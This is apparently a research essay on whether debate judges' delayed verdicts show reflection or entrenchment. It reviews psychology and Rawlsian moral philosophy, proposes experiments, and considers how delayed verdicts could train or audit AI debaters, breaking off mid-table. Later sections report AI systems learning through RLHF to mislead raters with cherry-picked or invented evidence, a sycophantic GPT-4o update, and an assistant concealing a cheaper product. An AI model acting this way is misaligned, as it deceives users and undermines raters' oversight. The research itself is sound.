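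Correction worked better when Ross and colleagues also explained how false impressions can survive it. Participants then generally gave up their mistaken beliefs about themselves. According to Greenspan and Loftus (2022), most early research also found that standard debriefing could not completely undo the effects of several kinds of manipulation. Later researchers tried longer and more personal debriefings, much like the second AI conversation that Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used to correct false conspiracy beliefs.

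### Becoming surer through thought alone

In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser found that people's opinions often become more extreme when they think about a subject, even if they learn nothing new. Their existing opinion influences which points come to mind, so a person who mildly favours the road charge will mostly think of points in its favour.

In an experiment by Clarkson, Tormala and Leone, people who had up to five minutes to think about something became more confident and more extreme in their attitudes than people who had one minute (described in Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*). Discussion can have a similar effect. Kogan and Wallach found in 1967 that groups often reached more extreme positions than their members had held on average, and that groups that discussed an issue changed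 more than groups that only listened to a recording of a discussion.

Suppose a judge leaves the debate 60% sure that the city should bring in the charge, spends the next month thinking and talking about faster buses, and returns 80% sure. The delayed verdict matches the immediate one and looks stronger, but the judge may never have reconsidered the argument about night-shift workers. Growing confidence is therefore poor evidence of reflection. It doesn't prove bias, though, since further thought can turn up good reasons. Many judges may think too little about the debate for the effect to matter.

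### Coming to believe one's own argument

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. According to dissonance theory, people often relieve it by changing the belief, especially if they chose the action freely. A judge who voted for the charge despite serious doubts might later drop the doubts because they conflict with the vote.

Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018), in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, followed this kind of change for about a week. They asked 106 students in Stockholm to write in favour of a proposal the students opposed, which would cut their financial aid by 20% whenever they failed an exam. The students could refuse, but none did. Their average support, on a scale from 0 to 7, was 0.58 before the essay, 1.33 straight afterwards and 1.25 about six days later. The standardised effect size, measured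 from the starting point, was 0.55 immediately and 0.50 at the follow-up. Support stayed the same among 59 students, rose among 41 and fell among six.

The experiment had no control group and included only students who initially opposed the proposal. Many of them started near the bottom of the scale, so ordinary variation in their answers would tend to move later ones up.

A much larger experiment, published in 2024, shows how much this can matter. Vaidis and Sleegers led 39 laboratories, which recruited 4,898 people. Nearly all the laboratories asked students about an unpopular proposal to raise tuition fees. Some students were reminded that they could refuse and then wrote in favour of the proposal, some were told to write in favour of it, and some suggested other topics for the university to look into. The table shows how free they felt to refuse and how much their support for the proposal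 rose, both on nine-point scales.

| Writing task | Felt free to refuse | Rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of the proposal, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 1.00 |
| In favour of the proposal, on instruction | 4.44 | 0.97 |
| On other topics, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.91 | 0.47 |

Support also rose by 0.47 points among students who wrote about something else, so nearly half of the rise among students who argued for the proposal did not come from their arguing for it. If the same was true in Stockholm, the essay's effect was about half as large as it appears.

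The reminder made people feel freer but did not change their attitudes, which contradicts a central prediction of dissonance theory. Discomfort did not seem to drive attitude change either, since in both studies people who felt worse while writing tended to end up less favourable to the proposal.

Critics replied that even the students who were told to write felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies reported support for the theory even though their low-choice groups felt even freer. They accept that one failed method doesn't disprove the whole theory. But the older evidence is thin, because the 1983 experiment they modelled the replication on had ten people in each group, and many others in the field were hardly larger.

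Writing in favour of the proposal did change attitudes, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who have to argue for a view may discover points in its favour. In a 1954 experiment by Janis and King, people who argued aloud for a prediction, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, were more likely to adopt it than people who did not argue. A view reached this way is not pure entrenchment, because it rests partly on reasons, but the person has looked for reasons on only one side.

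### Defending a choice one never made

Choice blindness is failing to notice that someone has secretly switched a person's choice for another. In the original experiment, people looked at photos of two faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenters sometimes handed them the other photo and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed few of the switches at the time and often gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

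Strandberg and colleagues tested whether the same trick could produce lasting changes in political attitudes. In two experiments, 372 people in Sweden used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 policy statements, such as that the state should take over the running of schools from local authorities. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant, but the tablet had moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, while the others also had to explain them. Participants could correct any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

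Participants rated the statements again later in the session and about a week afterwards. The table shows how far their attitudes had moved towards the false answer, in points on a 100-point scale. The figures are estimates from the researchers' combined analysis of both experiments.

| | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and confirmed it | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted the false answer and explained it | 30.3 | 20.2 |
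| Corrected the false answer, without explaining | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected the false answer, in the group asked to explain | 3.9 | 1.7 |

A week later, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's original view, compared with 12% and 17% of the answers that the tablet had not altered.

The table probably overstates the effect of the trick. People were more likely to correct answers they felt sure of, so the accepted answers include a larger share of weakly held opinions, which may have been easier to shift. The tablet altered a random selection of answers, so it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, whether or not people corrected them, with all the others. By that measure, attitudes shifted by about 12 or 13 points at first and were still shifted by 5 to 7 points a week later. Just over a third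 of the effect remained in the first experiment and three-fifths in the second.

The evidence that explaining an answer makes the change larger is weaker than the table suggests. Participants who had to explain their answers corrected slightly more of the altered ones, so the people who accepted altered answers may have differed between the two groups. Explaining made no significant difference across all the altered answers. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who talked about it for longer did not change more either.

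The trick also works on moral questions. In a survey by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (*Lifting the Veil of Morality*, 2012), 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversed answers, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said. Evidence that false answers also shift voting intentions is mixed. Earlier Swedish research found a shift, but Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017) found none in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they didn't notice the change, so some may have sensed that something was wrong.

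These experiments show that a judge can give fluent reasons for a verdict that were not the reasons they reached it. If a researcher asks why a judge still supports the road charge, the judge may invent an answer. Asking judges to explain an immediate verdict, as Liu and colleagues did in their detective experiment, might also make the verdict harder to change. A researcher could test this by asking only a random half of the judges for explanations.

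The political experiments can also be interpreted more favourably. In Scientific American, choice-blindness researchers suggest that people normally defend their opinions against criticism, but can consider an opinion's merits more freely when they believe it is already their own. If so, some participants whose views shifted were giving the other side a fair hearing, perhaps for the first time.

### Swapped preferences in AI training

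People who grade AI systems can also fail to notice when their choice has been switched. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps.

Wu also told 15 AI judges that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted the false claim, but they could still see their first answer in the conversation. When Wu removed the reasoning from that answer and left only the choice, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every false claim. Explicit pressure to change a choice was far more effective, succeeding about 91% of the time in the typical model.

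An AI judge that can see its earlier verdict may simply copy it, and one that changes its verdict under pressure may not have found a better argument. Developers have since replaced many of the models studied, but the same caution applies to any AI judge with a memory. Researchers should make sure the judge can't access its earlier verdict when they ask for a new one.

### Moral conviction and political identity

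Some opinions are more stable than others before any debate begins. Across five surveys, researchers asked 1,395 people about their attitudes to 19 topics, from coffee to same-sex marriage. They also asked how far each attitude had a moral basis, and measured the attitudes again between two days and two months later.

Attitudes with a stronger moral basis were more stable. When people saw a relatively strong moral basis for their attitudes, a 10-point difference between two people's first answers corresponded to a difference of about 8.5 points at the follow-up, compared with 7.3 points when they saw a relatively weak one. The effect varied between topics and seemed to be reversed for coffee. The surveys also can't show that moral conviction caused the stability, because people with strong convictions may spend more time with others who agree.

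Some research also finds that people with moral convictions resist persuasion and group pressure. Verdicts might then be most stable when judges are least open to argument, which would make a high retention ratio a misleading sign of a good debate. But the evidence is mixed, since in some research people with moral convictions resisted practical arguments more than others did, but not moral ones. For example, a judge who opposes the road charge as unfair to the poor might ignore figures about traffic but reconsider on learning that most of the city's poorest residents travel by bus.

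Political identity may make beliefs harder to change. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, 40 people read challenges to political and non-political statements they believed. Their average strength of belief fell by 1.28 points for the non-political statements but only 0.31 for the political ones. About seven weeks later, the 34 people who answered a follow-up were still 0.75 and 0.20 points below their starting positions. Roughly three-fifths of the change remained for both, so the political beliefs looked steadier mainly because the challenges had hardly changed them.

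Identity is only one possible explanation, since people may also have heard more of the political counterarguments before. But if loyalty to a party or group plays a part, it can lead judges to keep a verdict as well as to return to the group's old view.

### Reflection can last too

Exercises that encourage people to question themselves can also produce lasting change. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to increase intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and need revising. They randomly assigned 400 Americans to one of two kinds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

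In the reflective conversation, the AI system asked open questions for about 12 minutes. Participants explained intellectual humility in their own words, applied it to given situations, and then gave their own examples. The control group talked for a similar time about healthcare, pets or firefighters. Everyone rated six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", on a seven-point scale before the conversation, immediately after it and two weeks later.

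Humility scores rose by 0.26 points in the reflective group and 0.07 in the control group, a difference of 0.19. The difference was the same after 14 days, and Mahjabin and Baten report a retention ratio of 1.02. Their confidence interval still allows for a loss of about half the effect, so some decay may have gone undetected.

The larger weakness is that participants rated themselves. They had just spent 12 minutes learning that humility is good, which may have made them want to appear humble. Mahjabin and Baten argue that scores on such questionnaires correlate with relevant behaviour, such as looking for information, but their experiment did not test whether anyone became more willing to revise an actual opinion.

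Even with these doubts, the result is a useful warning about retention ratios. The humility scores rose and then stayed nearly level, and so did the Stockholm students' support for the cut in financial aid. But the first group had practised questioning their beliefs, while the Stockholm students had argued for one side of a question. A researcher who sees only a stable verdict can't tell which of these opposite processes produced it.

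### Keeping a settled conclusion

A judge can sensibly keep a verdict without going over the reasons again, since nobody can reopen every question each time it comes up. A judge who thought carefully about the road charge in May has good grounds for relying on that conclusion in June, much as a mathematician uses a theorem without proving it again. The judge also remembered both sides' arguments better in May.

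Reconsidering too readily is also risky, because a person who always yields to the latest argument will believe whatever the last skilful speaker wanted. Someone convinced that slavery is wrong has more reason to suspect a flaw in a clever defence of it than to abandon their view, even if they can't immediately answer the argument. Such firmness may become more valuable as AI systems become more persuasive.

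The defence is strongest for conclusions that someone reached carefully and that have survived serious challenges. It is much weaker for a verdict on a single fifteen-minute debate, particularly if the judge knew little about road charges beforehand. A judge who holds firm in such a case may be favouring the debater who persuaded them first, whether or not that debater had the better case.

The defence also doesn't cover the participants who went on believing their false test results. Anderson, Lepper and Ross, who continued the research on belief perseverance in 1980, suggest that a belief ought to return to its original state when all the evidence for it turns out to be worthless. By that standard, a judge may keep a verdict after forgetting the reasons for it, but not after learning that those reasons were false, unless other reasons support it. An unchanged verdict doesn't show whether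 the judge would give it up after learning that all the reasons for it were false, so a researcher has to test that separately.

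## What would tell reflection from entrenchment?

The American philosopher John Rawls asked which moral judgements people can rely on when there is no answer key, a problem much like the one behind delayed re-judging. Stability was one of his requirements, but he also wanted judges who would reconsider when they met new reasons. To find out whether debate judges would reconsider, a researcher has to give them a reason to change their minds and see whether they do.

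### Considered judgements

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, tried to work out moral principles from the verdicts of competent judges. He defined competence by abilities and habits, because defining it by the judges' opinions would have been circular when he wanted to use their verdicts to test the principles. A competent judge needs only normal intelligence and general knowledge, but must be able to imagine what a decision means for everyone it affects. They also look for reasons on both sides, watch for their own biases, and are willing to reconsider when offered new evidence or reasons.

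Rawls counted only some of competent judges' verdicts as considered judgements. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, must feel sure of it, and must not have reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and the judge must first have looked carefully into the facts and heard everyone concerned. The verdict must also be stable, by which Rawls meant that competent judges generally decide similar cases the same way at different times and places.

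A verdict on the road charge would meet few of these conditions. Judges hear both sides, but fifteen minutes is too short for a careful inquiry, and residents who drive have money at stake. Competent people would probably also disagree about the charge, and if they did, Rawls would not count anyone's verdict as considered, however firmly they held it. He preferred cases that were not especially difficult because he wanted reliable material for finding principles. His standard is therefore too strict to apply directly to debate verdicts, but it treats stability and openness to reasons as separate requirements.

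Rawls gave a shorter account in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the judge should have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. That means being reasonably well informed, not being frightened or upset, and having no personal stake in the answer. A cooling-off period can help a judge who is upset, but it doesn't remove a personal stake.

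Rawls also set aside judgements that people make hesitantly. Critics reply that low confidence doesn't justify discarding a judgement before examining it. Someone with far-right views may feel only a faint pull towards equality, and excluding that feeling would remove the judgement most likely to correct their other judgements. For the same reason, researchers should be careful about excluding unsure judges. A judge who is 55% sure of the road charge because they still worry about the night-shift workers may have reflected more than one who is 95% sure.

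### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgements, and a person reaches it by adjusting their judgements and principles until they agree with each other. Suppose a resident supports the road charge because people should pay for the costs they impose on others. By the same principle, people in remote houses should pay more for postage, which the resident thinks is unfair. The resident could accept higher rural postage, give up the principle, or limit it to costs that people can reasonably avoid. If they limit it, they may also have to change their view of the road charge and exempt night-shift workers who have no bus.

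Rawls distinguished a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person makes the opinions they already hold more consistent. In the wide version, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant knowledge from other fields, and may revise any judgement. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the process.

A common objection is that the result may be just well-organised prejudice. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief gives nobody else a reason to think it credible. If the initial beliefs are bad, making them consistent may only produce a coherent fiction. Kelly and McGrath give the extreme example of someone who calmly and confidently judges that killing at random is a moral duty. The usual account of considered judgements would not exclude this one.

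The main reply, drawing on T. M. Scanlon, is that justification comes more from the process than from the starting points. In wide reflective equilibrium, a prejudice has to survive the arguments against it, including evidence about where it came from. Screening out bad judgements in advance would require moral assumptions that the process is supposed to examine. Scanlon also accepts that someone can search conscientiously and still not be justified in their conclusions.

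The reply works only for people who would give up a prejudice if the arguments went against it, because considering more arguments changes nothing for anyone else. Even people willing to give up a prejudice may not notice everything that influences them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of moral questions affected professional philosophers' answers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

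### Four kinds of delayed verdict

Researchers should measure both whether judges repeat their verdicts and whether they respond to reasons. For example, four judges might all vote for the road charge straight after the debate.

- **Stable and responsive.** A nurse votes yes again a month later. She has thought about her colleagues on night shifts and decided that better buses would help them more than the charge would hurt them. She would vote no if the city spent the money on something else.
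- **Stable and unresponsive.** A shopkeeper also votes yes again. He has told his customers how he voted, and whenever one of them refutes an argument for the charge, he finds another.
- **Changed for reasons.** A retired teacher now votes no, because she has learned that the last bus leaves before the evening shift ends. She would vote yes if the city ran later buses.
- **Changed by drift.** A student now votes no without having learned or reconsidered anything, and may well say yes next week.

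If we group people only by whether they repeated their verdict, the nurse goes with the shopkeeper and the teacher with the student. But the nurse and the teacher have more in common, since both would change their answer for a good reason.

Keswani and colleagues sorted people in a somewhat similar way in their study of kidney allocation. They used each person's 60 choices per session to estimate how that person weighed facts such as a patient's time on the waiting list or number of children, then checked whether the estimates changed between sessions.

 

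Of the 404 participants, 147 were relatively steady in both their answers and how they weighed the facts, and 153 were relatively unsteady in both. Another 55 weighed the facts steadily but changed their answers more often. The remaining 49 gave steady answers but changed how they weighed the facts, so a person who repeats an answer has not always reached it in the same way.

Even this much data could not explain the changes. People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer facts in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why people change, and that researchers also need information about people's reasons.

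In their study of moral dilemmas, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked at why people reversed their answers. If people had changed their answers after reflection, those who were more open-minded or enjoyed thinking more should have changed more often. Open-mindedness made no detectable difference. People who enjoyed thinking more reversed slightly more often, while those better at overriding wrong first impressions reversed slightly less often. This is only weak evidence of drift, because the questionnaire on enjoying thought was unreliable, and reflective people may change less if they thought harder the first time. But Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, also found that reasons could not easily explain changes in answers to two general morality questionnaires.

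### A strong counterargument and a weak one

One way to test responsiveness is to give each judge a new argument against their delayed verdict and ask for their verdict again. A random half of the judges read a strong argument, and the others read a weak one of similar length and tone. For judges who support the charge, the strong argument might be evidence that a similar charge pushed traffic onto streets beside schools, and the weak one might be that the signs would look ugly.

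Reflective judges should move more for the strong argument than for the weak one. Entrenched judges should hardly move for either, while drifting judges may change equally often after both. Responses to the weak argument also show how many judges change their answer just because someone challenged it.

Suppose 1,000 debate judges and 1,000 consultancy judges return after four weeks, and 80% of each group repeat their first verdict. Those 800 judges in each group then read a counterargument. The figures in the table are invented.

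| | Debate judges | Consultancy judges |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated their first verdict after four weeks | 80% | 80% |
| Then changed it after a weak counterargument | 6% | 5% |
| Then changed it after a strong counterargument | 24% | 7% |
| Extra changes for the strong argument | 18 points | 2 points |

The groups look identical until they read the counterarguments. The debate judges then distinguish much more sharply between good and poor arguments. The difference between the groups is 16 points (95% confidence interval about 10 to 22). With only 250 returning judges in each group, the interval would widen to about 4 to 28.

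Counting changed verdicts without separating them by argument would be misleading. If 14% of a third group of judges changed their verdicts after the weak argument and 16% after the strong one, the average would be 15%, the same as for the debate judges. But the strength of the argument would have made little difference to the third group.

The hardest part is deciding which arguments are strong. If the researcher picks whichever arguments persuaded people most in a trial run, those arguments may just be the most eloquent. Having people on both sides rate plain summaries of the arguments would be better.

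Raters should also share the judges' range of values. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments about nine moral issues. Their results support the view that arguments about harm and fairness can move both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity move only conservatives. A liberal who ignores an appeal to authority may therefore be rejecting its premise rather than showing entrenchment.

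The strength of an argument sometimes has little effect on people's judgments. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two attempts to repeat an experiment by Paxton, Ungar and Greene, who had found that argument strength mattered more when people had time to reflect. Czech students read a strong or weak defence of consensual incest between adult siblings. Argument strength made no detectable difference among 347 students and a very small one among 717. Giving students two minutes to think did not change this in either group.

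A small gap between judges' responses to strong and weak arguments is therefore not enough to show that a debate has entrenched them. The researcher should give the same arguments to residents who saw no debate. If those residents respond to the strong argument and the judges don't, the debate may have entrenched the judges. The strong argument should be one that did not come up in the debate, because judges who have already considered it have no reason to move again. Confidence ratings also help, since a judge can reasonably drop from 95% to 75% sure and still vote yes.

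A new argument is also a new attempt at persuasion, so the judge's next answer shows how the judge responds to a challenge. The researcher should not treat that answer as a better version of the delayed verdict.

### Withdrawing a fact

Judges who respond to strong arguments may still have reached their original verdict for poor reasons. To test those reasons, the researcher can retract one of the facts that supported the verdict. Suppose the winning side in a debate about an invented city says that a road charge halved bus journey times. A random third of the judges see the debate without that figure. The others see it with the figure, and half of them learn just before the delayed verdict that the figure was false.

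After a correction, judges who respond to reasons should end up close to those who never heard the figure, while entrenched judges should stay close to those who still believe it. For example, support for the charge might be 50% among judges who never heard the figure, 60% among those who still believe it, and 56% among those who received the correction. Of the 10 points that the figure added, 6 would then remain after the correction.

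This design doesn't ask judges which facts they relied on, because the choice-blindness experiments showed that such answers can be unreliable. The researcher should still ask whether judges accept the correction, since a judge who doubts it has no reason to change their vote.

The result could still mislead in both directions. Judges who heard the figure may have later found sound reasons for the charge, so some of the 6 points could be legitimate. Others may distrust everything the winning side said after learning that one claim was false, which could push support below 50%. The researcher should also correct the figure for everyone before the study ends.

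Some evidence suggests that people adjust moral judgements when they learn new facts. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* tested whether people revise their judgement of an act after learning its context. But that experiment added facts, and people may find it harder to adjust when a fact is withdrawn, because they can keep the explanations they built around it.

### The losing side's best argument

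The researcher can also ask judges to state the best argument against their verdict and explain why it did not persuade them. A reflective judge should be able to give a specific objection and a relevant reply, while an entrenched judge is more likely to give a weak version of the objection or none.

*How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* used a simpler method than scoring written answers, which takes judgement. Participants answered yes or no to statements, such as one about banning prayer in public schools, then picked the arguments behind their answer from a list. They also picked the arguments they expected from someone who had given the opposite answer. In a debate experiment, the researcher could compare judges' predictions with the arguments that judges on the other side picked.

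People can forget an argument that they once weighed carefully, so a poor answer is weak evidence of entrenchment. They may also have reasons they cannot put into words. Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when people stand by a moral judgement while admitting they can't give reasons for it. Some researchers took such cases as evidence that feelings drive moral judgement, but *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) argues that reasons can explain them.

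A good answer can also be misleading. A skilled debater might give judges a memorable version of the opponent's argument and a neat reply, and a judge could repeat both without having thought about either. Asking all judges about an objection that neither side raised would make it harder to answer from memory, though it would also favour quick thinkers.

Asking judges to explain their verdict may also change it. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found that reflecting on reasons affected people's judgements about moral dilemmas. The researcher should therefore collect the delayed verdict before asking judges to explain anything.

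### A related case

Carro and colleagues tested whether judges could apply a corrected factual belief to a related question. A similar test can use two questions that share a principle. For example, a judge who supports the road charge because drivers should pay for the congestion they cause could be asked whether rail passengers should pay more on crowded trains.

A reflective judge should give matching answers, point to a relevant difference between the cases, or revise one answer. An entrenched judge may reject higher fares but keep supporting the road charge without being able to explain the difference.

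A single case can change a general belief, at least for a few hours. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people whether a surgeon may kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think this is wrong, but most also agree that in life-or-death situations one should do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. People who had considered the surgeon agreed less with that principle than people who had read other stories. The difference was 0.79 standard deviations immediately and 0.59 about six hours later, and the apparent decline was not statistically significant.

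Nobody had argued against the principle, so participants seem to have noticed the conflict themselves. But only 67 of the 195 people returned for the second part. Some may have agreed with the principle at first without realising that it could permit killing an innocent person. For them, the surgeon case would have clarified what the principle meant, and their underlying values might not have changed.

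No two policies are exactly alike, so an apparent contradiction can have a good explanation. Rail passengers already pay fares, for instance, and some cannot choose when they travel. Horne and colleagues suggest that people with strong convictions may also deny that a case is relevant, particularly if they have stated their view in public. It would help to use several related cases and to ask people on both sides beforehand how similar the cases are. Consistency doesn't prove reflection either, because a dogmatic person can apply one principle to everything.

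### Recording the first verdict

None of these tests shows why a judge has become entrenched. Giving an immediate verdict may be one cause. The researcher could test this with the random split suggested earlier, in which half the judges give no verdict until after the wait. Those judges could answer neutral questions about the session in place of the immediate verdict.

Laboratory research gives some reason to expect an effect. In *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, people who made a choice partway through a task gave less weight to the evidence that followed. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* found the same pattern in tasks involving numbers and visual patterns. Both studies used quick decisions with no moral content, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a road-charge verdict over a month.

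The researcher can combine this design with the counterarguments. If recording a verdict makes judges less responsive, the gap between strong and weak arguments should be smaller among those who recorded one. If recording a verdict cut the gap from 18 points to 9, the researcher would need a large study, with roughly 1,600 returning judges, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In the second experiment by Horne and colleagues, which had a similar design, some participants rated the principle about saving lives both immediately and six hours later, while others rated it only after the delay. Among those who rated it only once, people who had considered the surgeon still agreed with it less than people who had not. Rating it earlier made no detectable difference to the later rating, but the groups being compared had only 36 and 26 people, so a real difference could easily have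 gone undetected.

Judges who record nothing may still make up their minds during the debate, so this design measures the effect of recording a verdict, not of privately committing to one. The researcher also cannot tell which of those judges changed sides during the wait, and can only compare whole groups.

Giving the delayed verdict can itself commit a judge to it. A judge who has just repeated a yes may resist a counterargument they would have accepted a minute earlier. To check for this, the researcher could show the counterargument to a random part of each group before asking for the delayed verdict. The researcher would not yet know which side these judges were on, so each would need to be randomly assigned an argument for or against the charge.

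## Could delayed verdicts be used to train and check AI systems?

Developers could reward AI debaters for winning verdicts that last, or they could train on immediate verdicts as usual and ask a sample of judges again later to see how many of a debater's wins last. The second use looks more promising because delayed rewards would be slow and noisy, and a debater trained on them might learn to persuade people lastingly without being truthful.

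### Why immediate ratings can reward the wrong thing

Training on human ratings usually relies on a second model, called a reward model, which learns to predict the ratings. Developers then adjust the original model to produce answers the reward model scores highly, which lets them run far more trials than people could rate.

The reward model picks up the raters' weaknesses along with their good judgement. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises research in which people preferred answers that agreed with them and overestimated how factual assertive answers were.

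Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how such training affects the raters' accuracy. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more likely to be right. On the passage questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The answer key came from readers with no time limit, so the raters might have avoided some of these errors with more time to think.

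A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

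### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried letting raters see the consequences of advice before they rate it. They trained AI assistants to advise shoppers about products whose features only the assistant could see. In the ordinary version, a simulated shopper, played by a language model, rated the advice at the end of the conversation. In the hindsight version, the shopper chose a product, a separate model simulated what happened next, and the shopper then rated the advice. For example, the shopper might discover before giving a rating that a new television lacked the 8K resolution they needed.

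The method works by removing a reason to lie. The assistant can raise a shopper's expectations by exaggerating, and a rating given at the end of the conversation depends on those expectations. A delayed rating also reflects facts the assistant can't change, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 people. Participants rated the advice from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. The table also shows how much participants benefited from their decision, on a scale where an unsuitable product scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and the cheapest suitable product scores 1. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

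| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants equally well until they found out what they had bought, so immediate ratings would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest one.

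Hindsight training can still fail when the rater learns only part of what happened. In one simulated conversation, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant presented a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The shopper bought the $950 model, and learning that it had the right racks would not have revealed that a cheaper one did too.

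The method would be harder to apply to the road charge. A simulation would have to predict the charge's effects on traffic and buses, which is part of what the debaters disagree about, so its forecast could become another disputed claim in the debate. Even with a perfect forecast, the judge would have to weigh faster buses against the cost to night-shift workers.

### Returning to advice two days later

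Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed ratings from people using chatbots in everyday life. Their browser extension, BITE, prompted people to rate a conversation soon after it ended, and again when they opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

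Trust fell in 32 of the 71 pairs of ratings, rose in 8 and stayed the same in 31. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the ratings came from eight people. Trust was also the only one of five measures to change significantly (p = 0.045), and the change would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five measures.

Participants explained why they had revised their ratings. One had relied on ChatGPT when confidently emailing colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. Another raised their ratings after reading several research papers following a conversation about a school project. Gebreegziabher and colleagues attribute the revisions to events like these, and to people piecing together what they had asked and done, rather than to time alone.

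Neither experiment isolates the effect of time. Liang and colleagues' participants typically finished in about five minutes, so they learned something new with almost no delay. BITE's users had both a delay and new information, and the follow-up screen showed them the original conversation, which limited the effect of forgetting. Users were also asked whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which may have prompted some changes. A judge who hears nothing more about road charges for a month has only the delay, so these results are weak evidence about whether that judge's second verdict would be better.

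### Delayed verdicts as a reward

Training a debater usually involves many rounds in which the model debates, judges give verdicts, and developers adjust the model. If developers had to wait four weeks for each round's verdicts, they could complete only 13 rounds in a year. They could instead collect all the verdicts in one large batch, but the later stages of training would then rely on verdicts about an earlier version of the model.

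Delayed verdicts also make it harder to tell good debating from bad. Suppose one debater initially moves verdicts 10 points further than another, and 40% of that gap remains after a month, in line with *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The gap is then 4 points, but judges' answers vary as much as before. The number of verdicts needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the developer would need about six times as many verdicts, or (10 ÷ 4)². If 69% of judges returned, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the developer would need about nine times as many debates. If only about a seventh of the gap remained, like AI's persuasive effect in that study, the developer would need about 70 times as many debates at the same return rate.

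Attrition among judges could distort the reward as well as weaken it. If only returning judges count, a debater could gain by making judges who favor its opponent less likely to come back.

Developers could avoid waiting for verdicts during training by first collecting a few thousand delayed verdicts and training a reward model to predict them from debate transcripts. But the debater might discover techniques whose persuasive effect fades even though the reward model predicts it will last, and developers would need new delayed verdicts to detect this.

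### Delayed verdicts as an audit

In an audit, developers re-ask a random sample of judges but don't feed the answers back into training. A few thousand delayed verdicts are enough to be useful, and training can continue while the developers wait.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the latest round of training made a debater better at persuading judges in a way that lasts. The versions from before and after that round each debate the same opponent 3,000 times, with a different judge each time. A coin toss decides which side the debater argues, so a debater with no advantage would win about half the verdicts even if most judges already favoured the road charge. After four weeks, 2,100 of the judges for each version return. The table gives invented results for these judges.

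| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
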